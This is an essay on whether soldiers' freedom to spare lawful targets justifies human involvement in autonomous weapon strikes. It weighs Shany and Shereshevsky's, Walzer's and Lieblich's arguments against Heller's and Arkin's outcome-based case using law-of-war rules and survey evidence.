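# Human restraint beyond the law of war as a reason to keep people in decisions to strike

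## What the law of war permits and what it leaves to choice

Soldiers sometimes decline to attack an enemy whom they could lawfully kill. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, but it leaves them much choice about whom to attack. Weapons that pick their own targets have made that choice a subject of dispute. Some lawyers and philosophers hold that a person should take part in every decision to strike, because a machine built only to the legal standard would attack people whom a soldier might have spared. Others would judge the machine by its results, above all by how often it strikes someone it should not. Another concern is that soldiers may lose their moral judgment if they stop using it.

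An invented example shows where the law leaves a choice. Two states are at war. At dawn a sergeant is flying a small armed drone along the enemy's front line when she sees a man in enemy uniform walking from a stream towards his trench. He has a can of water in each hand and a rifle slung across his back. No civilians are nearby. The sergeant has authority to fire and expects that the man, if he lives, will be shooting at her side again by the afternoon. She watches him for half a minute, then turns the drone away.

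### Lawful targets

The water carrier is a lawful target, meaning a person or object that the law of war permits a party to attack at that moment. The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation mandated by states to promote this law, provides the text in *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. According to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. Customary law still binds states outside the treaty, and the ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), a non-binding guide, treats several of the central rules on attack as customary law.

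Under Article 43 of the Protocol, members of a party's armed forces, other than medical staff and chaplains, are combatants and have a right to take part directly in hostilities. An enemy may in turn attack them at almost any time, whether they are firing, sleeping or fetching water. For armed groups that do not belong to a state, the ICRC applies the same rule to members with a "continuous combat function", meaning those whose standing job in the group is to fight.

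The rule differs for civilians. Suppose that the man at the stream is a farmer who laid a mine on the road last night. Article 51(3) protects civilians "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. On the ICRC's reading, the farmer lost his protection while he was laying the mine, and on the way there and back if those trips were part of the operation. By morning he has it again, even if he has laid mines before. Lawyers call this the revolving door of civilian protection, and it frustrates armies that face the same man night after night. The ICRC defends it by arguing that a civilian's past conduct is a poor guide to what he will do next, and that a looser rule would get other civilians killed by mistake.

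Nobody may attack a person who is hors de combat, a French term for "out of the fight". Article 41 covers anyone in the enemy's power, anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and anyone too wounded or sick to defend himself, so long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. If the water carrier drops his cans and his rifle and raises his hands to the drone, the sergeant must not fire. A wound alone would not protect him. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, which defends the legality of many autonomous weapons, points out that even a badly wounded soldier remains a lawful target while he goes on fighting. The legal test is whether the attacker should have recognised the man's condition, given the information reasonably available. An infantryman at the lip of a trench can hear screams and look at a body before he shoots, so he may be held responsible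 for missing signs of incapacity that a helicopter crew often cannot detect.

An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. If a family had been filling cans beside the soldier, Article 57 would have required the sergeant to hold back when the expected harm to them was excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Attacking one man carrying water would have brought little military advantage.

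### Permission and duty

In the engagement as it happened, the law would have allowed the sergeant to fire but did not require her to. This distinction is central to *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025), which holds that the laws of war permit force against legitimate targets under certain conditions but never oblige anyone to use it, so the choice stays with the soldier and others in the chain of command. The paper describes this reading as uncontested, and the text of the Protocol supports it. The Protocol's articles on attack impose duties to verify targets, to warn civilians where circumstances allow and to call off a strike that turns out to be unlawful, but no duty to carry out a strike.

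In a June 2025 blog post, Shany and Shereshevsky describe the law as a ceiling on the harm that parties may do, with the harm they actually do falling somewhere below it. They base an argument against autonomous weapons on this gap. The water carrier survives when soldiers do less harm than the law allows. If the sergeant has an obligation to fire, it comes from her own army's orders and her state's military law.

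The law is less settled on how much force may be used against a lawful target. The ICRC warns that a person's lack of protection is not the same as a legal entitlement to kill him "without further considerations", and it recommends using no more force than a legitimate military purpose requires. If that is the law, a patrol that could seize the water carrier at no risk to itself may have a duty to take him alive, and sparing his life would then be mere compliance with the law. The ICRC does not claim a general duty to capture, but Shany and Shereshevsky note that key states and commentators still largely rejected its guidance on this point, and the common understanding is that no such obligation existed before the ICRC issued that guidance. On either view, the sergeant's decision to spare the man goes beyond what the law requires, because she has no troops within reach of him and killing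 him would serve a plain military purpose.

### Restraint beyond the law

Restraint beyond the law means declining to carry out an attack that the law of war permits. Several other kinds of holding fire look the same to an outside observer.

If the man had surrendered and an officer ordered the sergeant to kill him anyway, the law would require her to refuse. Refusing might take more courage than she needed at the stream, but obeying would make her a party to a crime. Shany and Shereshevsky observe that criminal law treats soldiers as having enough freedom of choice to answer for their acts, even under heavy pressure from comrades and superiors.

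With a poorer camera, the attacker might be unable to tell whether the figure by the stream is a soldier or a villager in a drab jacket, or whether a rifle or a tool hangs from his shoulder. When there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires the attacker to treat him as one. The ICRC extends the presumption to doubt about whether a civilian's conduct amounts to taking a direct part in hostilities, and to doubt about whether someone has joined an armed group. Article 52(3) contains a similar presumption for homes, schools, places of worship and other objects that normally serve civilian purposes. Holding fire under these rules is again a legal duty.

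The rule does not require certainty, which is rarely possible in war. The ICRC asks for as much certainty as an attacker can reasonably reach in the circumstances, and distinguishes this from the strict standard that criminal courts apply. How much is reasonable depends on the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation, and the harm that a wrong decision would do to the attacker's own side or to people the law protects. A sergeant with fuel for another hour and no threat to her unit should look longer than one whose comrades are under fire, but at some point even the first sergeant will have looked long enough to satisfy the law.

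Rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when its members may fire, and they are often stricter than the law. If the sergeant's orders forbid strikes on lone soldiers away from a fighting position, she spares the water carrier by obeying. The commander who wrote the order has shown restraint beyond the law, perhaps to save munitions or to avoid provoking the other side, but the sergeant has made no choice about this man.

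A weapon that met the legal standard would not fire on a surrendering soldier and would hold fire in cases of legal doubt, and its makers could program it to follow many rules of engagement. Stories of soldiers who refused to massacre prisoners therefore show little about what an army would lose by replacing its soldiers with lawful machines. If it would lose anything, it would be in cases like the stream, where neither law nor orders forbade an attack.

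Even there, motives vary. The sergeant might have let the man go for a tactical reason, so that he would lead her drone to his dugout. Shany and Shereshevsky list moral regard for the sanctity of life, compassion, and the political wish to limit carnage so that reconciliation comes sooner, and they also include restraint for no apparent reason. Three motives recur in the argument over machines, and better information affects them differently.

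Mercy is the simplest reason for restraint. The sergeant knows that the man is a lawful target and that killing him would help her side, but she spares him for his own sake. A sharper camera would not change her mind, and seeing his face might make her more determined to spare him.

Doubt beyond the legal threshold is a different motive for restraint. She has enough evidence to satisfy Article 50(1) but still hesitates, because a mistake would be irreversible or because something in the man's walk does not fit. She would fire if she could learn for certain who he was, so this is the only one of the motives that better sensors could in principle make unnecessary.

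Moral intuition is harder to define. The sergeant has no doubt about the facts and may feel no pity, but killing a man who is carrying water in both hands seems wrong to her, even though she could not state the rule it breaks. She may have noticed something that the law leaves out. She may also be squeamish, or favor people who look like her own.

### Where a person can act

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Shany and Shereshevsky use a definition of this kind and note that international law has no formal one. Their standard example is a drone that loiters over a battlefield, uses an algorithm to find targets and fires missiles at them. They think full-fledged systems of this kind are still largely in the future. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* applies much the same definition more literally and so counts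 many existing weapons, including missiles that home in on radar signals and the guns that warships have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. Much of the disagreement comes from considering different kinds of weapons, since a gun that shoots down missiles meets the definition but doesn't target people.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to strike to a person. Several armed forces already use such software.

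People can influence an attack by either kind of system at several points. The first is design, when engineers and the officers who instruct them decide what the machine will treat as a target. They could set a limit stricter than the law, such as a ban on attacking anyone who is not holding a weapon, but they make rules for classes of people and will never see the water carrier. At activation, a commander chooses the place, the hours and the kinds of target. He knows this stretch of front, but he too decides before the water carrier has walked down to the stream.

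Approval and veto come later, when there is a particular person to look at. Under a rule of approval, the weapon cannot fire until someone approves the strike; military writers describe that person as "in the loop". Someone "on the loop" has a veto, which means he watches and can stop an attack that will otherwise go ahead. If the sergeant hesitates, the man with the cans lives if the weapon needs her approval but dies if she has only a veto. A weapon she supervises with only a veto still fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, because it will fire if she does nothing.

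Diplomats and lawyers often discuss this as "meaningful human control", a phrase loose enough to cover any of these moments. Shany and Shereshevsky adopt a narrow definition, which requires that an operator be able to intervene in the targeting decision during the engagement. This includes approval and veto but not design or deployment.

How a decision-support system is designed and activated affects which names or images the operator sees, and in what order. The software might mark the water carrier as an enemy soldier and place him fourteenth on a list. But a person must approve the strike before it happens, and that person can reject the recommendation for any reason or none. For Shany and Shereshevsky, even this constrained choice may be enough to meet their concern about human dignity. How often a tired operator with a long list would reject a recommendation is a disputed factual question.

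### Results and procedure

A system meets an outcome standard if its measured results are good enough. The obvious test is to compare its rate of unlawful strikes with that of soldiers. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, for instance, says a weapon should recognise enemy uniforms at least about as well as a human combatant could in a similar situation.

The count of unlawful strikes stays at zero whether the sergeant kills the water carrier or spares him. The legal review that states must give new weapons has the same limitation, at least on an ordinary reading, since Article 36 of the Protocol requires them to determine whether international law would prohibit a weapon's use in some or all circumstances. A weapon that killed every soldier who went for water could pass. An evaluator might instead count all deaths, including lawful ones. The man's survival would then show up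 in the figures, but so should any harm that results from leaving him in the fight, and someone would have to decide how to weigh one against the other.

A procedural requirement is a rule that a person must take part in the decision in a stated way, whatever the measured results. For example, an order might require an officer to view each target and approve each strike. Such a rule guarantees an opportunity for restraint but not its use, since an officer who glances at the screen and approves every request has complied. A state could impose both kinds of rule, and they are compatible as long as human involvement also reduces unlawful strikes. They conflict once a machine complies with the law better without human involvement.

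Suppose an autonomous weapon makes fewer unlawful strikes than soldiers would in the same conditions, and attacks every lawful target it finds. Is that record enough to approve the weapon, or must a person who is free to refuse still take part in each decision to strike?

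## The case for keeping a human free not to fire

Writers who want a person in every decision to strike often start from stories of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not shoot. The American philosopher Michael Walzer gathered five of these stories in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), in a passage headed "Naked Soldiers". Shany and Shereshevsky use the passage to show what an autonomous weapon would take away. All five storytellers did fire their weapons in battle, so a general inability to shoot does not explain why they held back.

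### Two soldiers who held fire

George Orwell (1943), in *Looking back on the Spanish war*, recalls a morning outside Huesca when he was fighting for the Republic in the Spanish Civil War. He and another man had gone out in the dark to snipe at the Fascists from a ditch near their trench, and were still there when it got light. When Republican aircraft came over, a man jumped out of the trench and ran along the parapet in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot. He explains that he had come to fight "Fascists", but that a man in that state is "visibly a fellow-creature, similar to yourself".

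Walzer omits a clause when he quotes this passage, and Shany and Shereshevsky repeat the omission. In that clause Orwell admits that he was "thinking chiefly about getting back to our trench" while the enemy watched the planes. He also doubted that he could hit a running man at a hundred yards, and a shot might have drawn attention to him and his companion, who had open ground behind them. He says that the trousers were only part of the reason he didn't shoot. He concludes that the incident demonstrates "nothing very much", because such things happen all the time in war.

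Emilio Lussu's case is clearer. Serra's *Guerra e pacifismo nelle riflessioni di Emilio Lussu* describes him as a legendary captain of Italy's Sassari Brigade in the First World War and an ardent supporter of Italy's entry into it. One night, while still a lieutenant, he and a corporal moved up to a spot overlooking the Austrian trenches. In the morning he watched the Austrians drink their coffee and was surprised to find ordinary men in a place he had come to imagine as barely human. A young officer appeared and Lussu took aim. When the officer lit a cigarette, Lussu wanted one too.

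Lussu had good cover and plenty of time to think. He believed that the war was necessary and that it was his duty to fire. But leading a hundred men against another hundred seemed to him quite different from picking out and shooting one man who suspected nothing, which he thought was murder. He asked the corporal whether he would take the shot, and the corporal also refused. Lussu concluded that making war is one thing and killing a man is another. Mannu's *Fare la guerra è una cosa, uccidere un uomo è un’altra cosa*, an Italian study of violence in Lussu's books, takes its title from that conclusion.

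Walzer thinks these soldiers were free to shoot, because an army trains and arms its members to fight, which leaves them open to attack even while they are resting. But he argues that an enemy who tries to kill us cuts himself off from us only temporarily, and that seeing him do something ordinary, such as smoking or pulling up his trousers, can restore the connection. The soldier aiming at him then recognises a fellow creature whose life is worth as much as his own. Walzer takes this recognition to be what we mean when we say that someone has a right to life, so he places the refusals to fire close to the heart of the rules of war even though no rule required them.

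He describes the refusals as acts of kindness that come more from passion than from principle. He also compares them to supererogation, which means doing more good than duty requires, but adds that these soldiers are better described as doing less than they were permitted to.

### The argument from the structure of the law

Shany and Shereshevsky take something more general from the stories. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons will one day obey the law of war as well as soldiers do, or better, and they object all the same. Their first objection concerns the kind of law this is, and its steps are roughly these:

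1. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets and never commands them.
2. People may therefore do less harm than the law allows, and sometimes they do.
3. The gap between the harm the law permits and the harm people actually do is an essential part of how the law makes war more humane.
4. An autonomous weapon built to comply with the law, and to no stricter standard, could attack every lawful target it finds.
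5. Such a weapon would close the gap without breaking a single rule.
6. There is therefore a strong reason, though not a conclusive one, to keep a person able to intervene in each attack.

Shany and Shereshevsky warn that lawful machines could in this way raise actual harm to the most the law allows. Suppose, for example, that a hundred enemy soldiers, all lawful targets, come within range of an infantry unit over some months. The unit kills eighty of them, lets twenty go, and unlawfully kills six civilians. An autonomous weapon in the same place kills all hundred soldiers and unlawfully kills one civilian. Unlawful deaths fall from six to one, but total deaths rise from 86 to 101.

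The machine does better if only unlawful strikes count. Under the structural argument, the twenty spared soldiers count too. That does not settle the comparison, and many people would still choose the machine because it would save five civilians.

The third premise is open to doubt. Shany and Shereshevsky believe that the treaties' drafters were trying to promote this humanising effect, but there is a more mundane explanation for the law's permissive form. States that met to limit war had no reason to impose duties to attack on each other. The absence of such duties shows that the law leaves room for mercy, but it is weak evidence that anyone designed the law for that purpose.

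The fourth premise is a prediction about how armies would program and use their weapons. It may not hold, because ammunition is limited and a commander might confine a weapon to a small area or a few kinds of target. A commander could also order human soldiers to attack every lawful target in reach, which in theory would close the gap between what the law permits and what soldiers do, without any machines. Shany and Shereshevsky would answer that the soldiers could still refuse. They fear a battlefield where an army constantly uses all the force the law permits against every lawful target, whereas in the past people were selective.

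### Choice as a part of dignity

Shany and Shereshevsky's other objection concerns human dignity, and it would stand even if restraint never saved a life. The idea of dignity is common in this debate, and they begin with what they find unsatisfactory in earlier uses of it. Some critics say a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes, and so treats its victim as a mere object. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that justice depends on human reason and that people cannot delegate it to an automated process.

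The trouble with both claims is that people write the software and send the weapon out, so human reason has already entered the decision. An infantryman may fire at coordinates from a distant headquarters, knowing almost nothing about who is there. If engineers have programmed a weapon to attack only lawful targets, his decision is not obviously morally better than theirs.

Shany and Shereshevsky answer that the infantryman can still change his mind. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that an autonomous person is part author of his own life. People need to believe that others have not decided the course of their lives in advance, most of all when life is at stake. A soldier who can refuse to fire keeps a part of himself that his role in the war does not control, and the person in his sights can hope until the last moment that he will refuse. Once nobody can intervene in a weapon's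 operation, neither the officer who deployed it nor the person it attacks can reasonably believe that the attack might end differently.

For Shany and Shereshevsky, the reason for sparing someone hardly matters, and they accept even confusion or a whim. Walzer's soldiers, by contrast, hold fire because they have recognised something about the man in front of them.

### If restraint saved nobody

Several other writers and organisations have defended human involvement on related grounds. To see how their arguments differ, suppose careful research found that human restraint saves no lives overall, because angry and frightened soldiers kill as many extra people as merciful soldiers spare.

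Christof Heyns, a former UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, drew attention to attacks that are "lawful, but awful". In a 2017 article that Shany and Shereshevsky quote, he wrote that people sometimes hold back from such attacks, and that if armies set their weapons to use all the force the law allows, people who might have lived will die. Evidence about deaths could refute that claim. But Heyns also argued that someone facing a machine cannot appeal, "futile or not", to the humanity of the enemy. This second argument does not depend on how many people die, because he thought the target loses something even where the appeal would have failed.

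Arguments from compassion rest mostly on the claim that it protects people whom the law leaves exposed, and that removing the soldier removes this protection. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, cites *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic, for the point that robotic weapons would lack the ability to empathise with soldiers or civilians. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller suspects that soldiers' cruelty might cancel out their compassion, in which case there would be no net protection to lose. Some critics hold that killing without any capacity for feeling is morally deficient in itself, and they could keep their objection even if Heller were right.

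The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus would also keep a human in the decision to strike. In *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) he argues that robots lack "the ability to do otherwise: not to shoot the target". A soldier can put his gun down out of pity for the man in front of him, and Leveringhaus thinks this freedom, at the point of applying force, is essential to keeping our humanity in war. Shany and Shereshevsky share his concern but rely less on pity.

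Shany and Shereshevsky concede that existing law does not clearly prohibit autonomous weapons. They cite the ICRC's 2021 position, which they say emphasises ethical considerations and calls on states to agree to ban some uses of these weapons. That position does not clearly support a right to refuse, because the ethical considerations could concern deaths, dignity or both.

### A duty to think about each case

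Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, argues from administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers over individuals. The talk, given to a UN meeting of experts in Geneva, draws on a chapter he wrote with Eyal Benvenisti. He points out that most wars today are between a state and armed groups, often on the territory of a failing state. In his view, the attacking state then exercises power over the people who live there, much as a government does, and has some of a government's duties toward them.

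Officials who hold discretionary power must consider each case on its facts and may not commit in advance to a fixed answer. Lieblich finds a similar duty in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires constant care to spare civilians during military operations. He reads it to require that people exercise judgment until the last moment before an attack. On this reading, deploying a weapon that runs on a pre-programmed algorithm breaches the duty because its response is set in advance.

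He gives two grounds for the duty. The first is that considering someone's particular case is a way of respecting that person, which would be true even if restraint saved nobody. The second is the quality of decisions. He thinks war is so complicated that rules fixed in advance will produce bad results in the long run, even if they work well in some engagements. This is a forecast, so a long record of good results from autonomous weapons would count against it.

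Lieblich argues that a commander does not exercise enough discretion merely by choosing to deploy an autonomous weapon. If the commander cannot predict what the weapon will do, he has not made the decision about the people it attacks. If he can predict it exactly, the weapon is too crude to apply the law's more complex rules. The second claim seems too strong, since a commander might know that a weapon reliably recognises tanks without being able to list in advance every tank it will find. A bullet also leaves its user no chance to reconsider, but it lands almost at once, whereas an autonomous weapon might operate for a long time while the situation changes. Landmines also act after a delay, which Lieblich regards as a reason to worry about them.

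Shany and Shereshevsky defend a freedom, which a soldier can exercise on a whim, whereas Lieblich defends a duty to deliberate. A sergeant who spared one man and shot the next without thinking about either would breach that duty. The duty is also owed mainly to civilians. Lieblich admits that if enemy soldiers are open to attack simply because of their status, nobody needs to exercise real discretion before killing them. He replies that the moral case for killing soldiers rests at least partly on the threat they pose, so some judgment must remain, and that battlefields without civilians are rare. These replies offer fairly weak support in the case of the water carrier, who is in uniform and alone at a stream.

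### From moral argument to legal rule

No treaty explicitly requires that a person be able to intervene in each attack, so Shany and Shereshevsky look for a basis in more general law, such as the Martens clause. This provision, more than a century old, refers to "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience", and lawyers use it to fill gaps between specific rules. They warn that using it to derive new duties from the general principle of humanity could also let military lawyers derive new permissions from the general principle of military necessity, such as permission to withhold consent to relief operations. Shany and Shereshevsky would prefer a new treaty but doubt that states will agree on one soon.

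They think human rights law offers more. When it conflicts with the law of war, the more specific rule normally prevails, and in combat that rule usually comes from the law of war. But the law of war does not address how being attacked by a machine affects human dignity, just as it contains little on data protection. They therefore think human rights law can address the question without contradicting the law of war.

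Their main text is paragraph 65 of General Comment 36, published in 2019 by the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Committee wrote that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions about the right to life. It concluded that nobody should develop such weapons and put them into operation, in war or in peace, until their use is shown to comply with that right and other international law.

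This puts the burden of proof on the states that want the weapons but does not ban them. The paragraph mentions compassion, judgment and legal responsibility, but not explicitly a freedom to refuse. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that it raises questions without answering them. They also disclose that Heyns and one of them, Shany, were members of the Committee at the time, so the paragraph is not wholly independent support for their view.

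### Two concessions

Shany and Shereshevsky accept that other considerations could override the case for human control, especially if autonomous weapons dramatically outperformed people and considerably reduced the suffering of war. A state that wanted to use such weapons would have to show that they were likely to improve compliance with the law by enough to make up for the loss of humanity and dignity. They suggest the legal review of new weapons as the natural place to show this. Philosophers call this kind of view threshold deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even if they do more good than harm, unless the good is great enough to justify them. According to Shany and Shereshevsky, Leveringhaus takes a similar approach.

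Lieblich observes that anyone who rejects autonomous weapons whatever the results must prefer a greater loss of life to a smaller one, merely because the smaller one involved a machine. Shany and Shereshevsky's concession lets them avoid that conclusion, but it also means that they no longer defend a strict procedural requirement. They defend a strong presumption in favour of one, and they do not say how many lives would have to be saved to overcome it. Their argument is compatible with any threshold from a single life to ten thousand.

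Shany and Shereshevsky also concede that engineers might build a machine that obeys the law and sometimes holds back when the law would let it fire. This would weaken the structural argument, since actual harm could stay below what the law permits even without soldiers. They are less sure how it would affect the dignity argument, because software would still have scripted each act of restraint. They see few signs that any state has concrete plans for such a weapon.

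### Random and cruel choices

If a whim is reason enough to spare someone, it is unclear what a whim has to do with dignity. A weapon could use a random number generator to hold fire on one lawful target in twenty. Nobody could predict whether the water carrier would live, and he might have a better chance than he would with an experienced sniper. If an open future were all that mattered, this weapon would satisfy the dignity argument. Shany and Shereshevsky would presumably reject it, given what they say about scripted restraint, so it must also matter to them that a person makes the choice.

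Yet the water carrier would see little difference between a soldier who spares people at random and the random number generator. The best answer is probably that the soldier, unlike the generator, could have listened. He acted on a whim this time, but he can notice a pair of trousers or a cigarette and be moved by it. Heyns's point about appealing to the enemy's humanity fits this well. So the argument can still hold when choices are random, but only if choice is valuable because of the capacity for pity and moral judgment, which Shany and Shereshevsky had tried to leave out of the argument.

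Cruelty is a more awkward problem for this argument, because the freedom that let Lussu lower his rifle also lets a soldier spare men who look like his own friends and shoot the rest. Shany and Shereshevsky raise the problem of anger and cruelty against arguments from compassion, and believe that their own argument avoids it because it makes no claim that human feeling reduces harm. They are right up to a point. A record of atrocities does not refute a claim about the value of choice, though it does make it easier for a machine to meet the threshold they have conceded. But it is hard to see what dignity a man gains from being killed out of hatred by someone who could have let him go, and he might well prefer to be killed by the machine.

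Separating the freedom to refuse from the freedom to attack removes part of the difficulty. An army could let a person reject any target that a lawful machine proposes, but not add targets. A cruel operator could then deny people mercy, but he could not kill anyone the machine had not proposed as a target. This arrangement fits the definition of human control that Shany and Shereshevsky use, and it is enough for their argument. The operator could still show favouritism by sparing only people he liked.

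The target's side of the argument has a further problem. Saxon points out that the law of war has never required a combatant to give his enemy a reason before killing him, and that people killed in a lawful bombardment are unlikely to know how anyone reached the decision. In his view, dignity depends on how we are treated and why, not on who or what treats us that way. He adds that an international criminal tribunal has distinguished murder from outrages upon personal dignity. A person facing a lawful machine could also still change the outcome by surrendering, because the machine would then have to stop, yet Shany and Shereshevsky write as though nothing he did could matter.

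Supporters of the dignity argument might reply that dignity depends partly on what people believe about their situation, and that a man under human fire can at least hope for mercy. But a man who hears a drone overhead usually cannot tell whether anyone is watching through it. And if belief were what counted, an army could protect his dignity by falsely telling him that someone was.

Saxon thinks the real injury is to the living, who give up the responsibility to reason about some of the gravest decisions a person can make. Walzer's stories fit that reading better. The poet Robert Graves, another of Walzer's soldiers, saw a German taking a bath, did not like the idea of shooting a naked man, and handed the rifle to a sergeant, who killed him. Graves was free to refuse, but his refusal did not save the German. Lussu's choice did save a life, but the Austrian officer could not have hoped for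 mercy because he did not know that anyone was aiming at him.

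## The case for judging weapons by their results

People who judge weapons by their results care most about how many people die who should have been safe, such as a farmer whom a patrol mistakes for a fighter. They accept that soldiers sometimes show mercy, but they think defenders of mercy imagine a calm and clear-sighted soldier, when people in combat are often frightened, tired, angry and quick to see what they expect to see. They want armies to use a machine if it would kill fewer civilians than such soldiers do.

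Heller argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that the law may even require states to use autonomous weapons. He takes the duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to mean that a state must use such a weapon if doing so would reduce civilian casualties, whereas Lieblich finds in the same article a duty to keep human judgment until the last moment. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller also object on moral grounds to rejecting machines that follow the law better than soldiers do. Like Lieblich, they observe that this would mean accepting more deaths, and they say that such a preference would hardly be ethical.

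Some critics of autonomous weapons concede part of this argument. Heller cites a 2013 report in which Heyns wrote that if machines could comply with the law better than people, there could be an obligation to use the machines. Heller also quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, an opponent of these weapons, who grants that fewer civilian deaths would make a strong case for deploying them.

### A machine that can wait

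The roboticist Ronald Arkin did much to develop this position. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he predicts that robots will behave better in battle than soldiers do. The first of his six reasons is that a robot does not need to protect itself.

Suppose a car speeds towards a soldier at a checkpoint. The driver may be a suicide bomber or a man taking his wife to hospital. The soldier would learn more by waiting, but a possible bomb would get closer, so he may fire while he is still unsure. A robot at the same checkpoint could let the car drive right up to it. If the driver was a bomber, the army would lose a machine rather than a soldier. Arkin concludes that robots have no need to shoot first and ask questions later.

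Four of his other reasons also concern the quality of the decision. Robots could carry better sensors than human eyes, including radar that works through walls. They could combine information from many sources faster than a person can, and engineers could build them without the fear and anger that cloud a soldier's judgment. Arkin expects robots to avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. He cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. His last reason is that robots working beside soldiers could observe and report their crimes, which might deter some of those crimes.

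Only part of this supports taking the person out of the decision. A robot can watch for crimes without carrying a gun. A soldier who steers an armed robot from a safe distance can also wait for the car, because he is out of danger, and he still decides when to fire. The sergeant at the stream could watch the water carrier for half a minute because he was out of danger too. Waiting can also put other people at risk. If the car is heading for a barracks full of sleeping troops, a robot that holds fire may let them die.

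Arkin does not claim that robots will behave perfectly. He described his laboratory's work as very preliminary and listed unsolved problems, including how a machine could reliably tell combatants from noncombatants.

### What soldiers told the Army

Arkin supports his low opinion of human conduct with a survey from the Iraq war. The US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (2006) collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between August and October 2006. According to *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), this was the first such team to include Marines and to examine ethical conduct.

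About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants, meaning they had unnecessarily hit or kicked someone or damaged Iraqi property. Just under 10% said their unit modified its rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and 17% of all respondents agreed that troops should treat every noncombatant as an insurgent. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or obtain important information about insurgents.

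In the same survey, 55% of soldiers and 40% of Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. For needless damage to private property, 43% of soldiers and 30% of Marines said they would. Most had received ethics training, yet 28% of soldiers and 31% of Marines had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond.

Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels, and troops who had lost a member of their team committed more violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that hitting and kicking were also about twice as common among soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems.

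Army officials read the results more favourably. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, one official stressed that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them. That is hard to reconcile with the tenth of troops who admitted mistreatment, although far more would allow torture than admitted abusing anyone themselves. The team chose units that had seen the most combat, according to an Associated Press report in the Sun Journal, so the percentages do not describe American troops in general.

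None of the survey findings that Arkin lists is a rate of unlawful killing, so they can't be compared with a machine's record of strikes. They mostly concern beliefs, physical abuse and property damage, and an armed drone over a front line would replace few of the house searches and roadside stops where such abuse happens. None of them covers the treatment of enemy fighters. A Marine who thinks that all noncombatants are insurgents is dangerous to villagers, but we can't tell from his answer whether he would shoot an enemy soldier who was carrying water.

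This kind of conduct can also change. After US soldiers received battlefield ethics training from their own leaders, the share who said they had damaged property needlessly fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36% to 59%. These are again soldiers' accounts of themselves, but they suggest that an army could improve its results without replacing anyone.

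### Fear, fatigue and expectation

Heller's evidence is more directly about the decision to shoot. In one experiment he cites, researchers made police officers anxious and then showed them suspects who either had a gun or were trying to surrender. The officers' errors almost doubled, and they shot nearly one in five of the surrendering suspects. In a study of Norwegian military cadets who had gone without sleep, 59% were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody could positively identify as combatants.

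Soldiers also mistake their own side for the enemy. Trabucco and Heller report that in the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire accounted for 27 of the 35 tanks and fighting vehicles that US forces lost. They attribute such errors partly to bias, since a gunner who expects to meet the enemy is more likely to see an unknown vehicle as hostile.

People far from danger can also have this bias. In Kabul in 2021, an American drone strike on a car killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had expected an Islamic State attack from a car of that make and model in that place. The general who investigated the strike blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits a belief and overlook what does not. The operators had seen people moving around unexpectedly in the compound but did not change their minds.

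Heller doubts that training can do much to prevent such errors. He reports that warning people about their biases or urging them to take more care has little reliable effect, and that experienced naval officers in one simulation showed the same biases as trainees. This is compatible with the success of ethics training, since a soldier who has learned not to kick a prisoner can still mistake a farmer for a fighter.

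### Compassion towards civilians

Heller separates two versions of the claim that soldiers' compassion makes war more humane. Human Rights Watch has argued that compassion safeguards civilians, while Leveringhaus values a soldier's freedom to spare an enemy. The law already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, so only the second version concerns restraint beyond the law.

Heller's first reply is meant to answer both. He argues that most modern killing happens at a distance, and that compassion makes no difference to a bombardier at 25,000 feet or a soldier who fires a rocket at a target fifty miles away. He thinks it matters little more to a drone operator, who he says sees people as moving smudges on a screen. But how much an operator sees depends on the camera and the height of the drone, and the sergeant at the stream could see two cans of water and a rifle.

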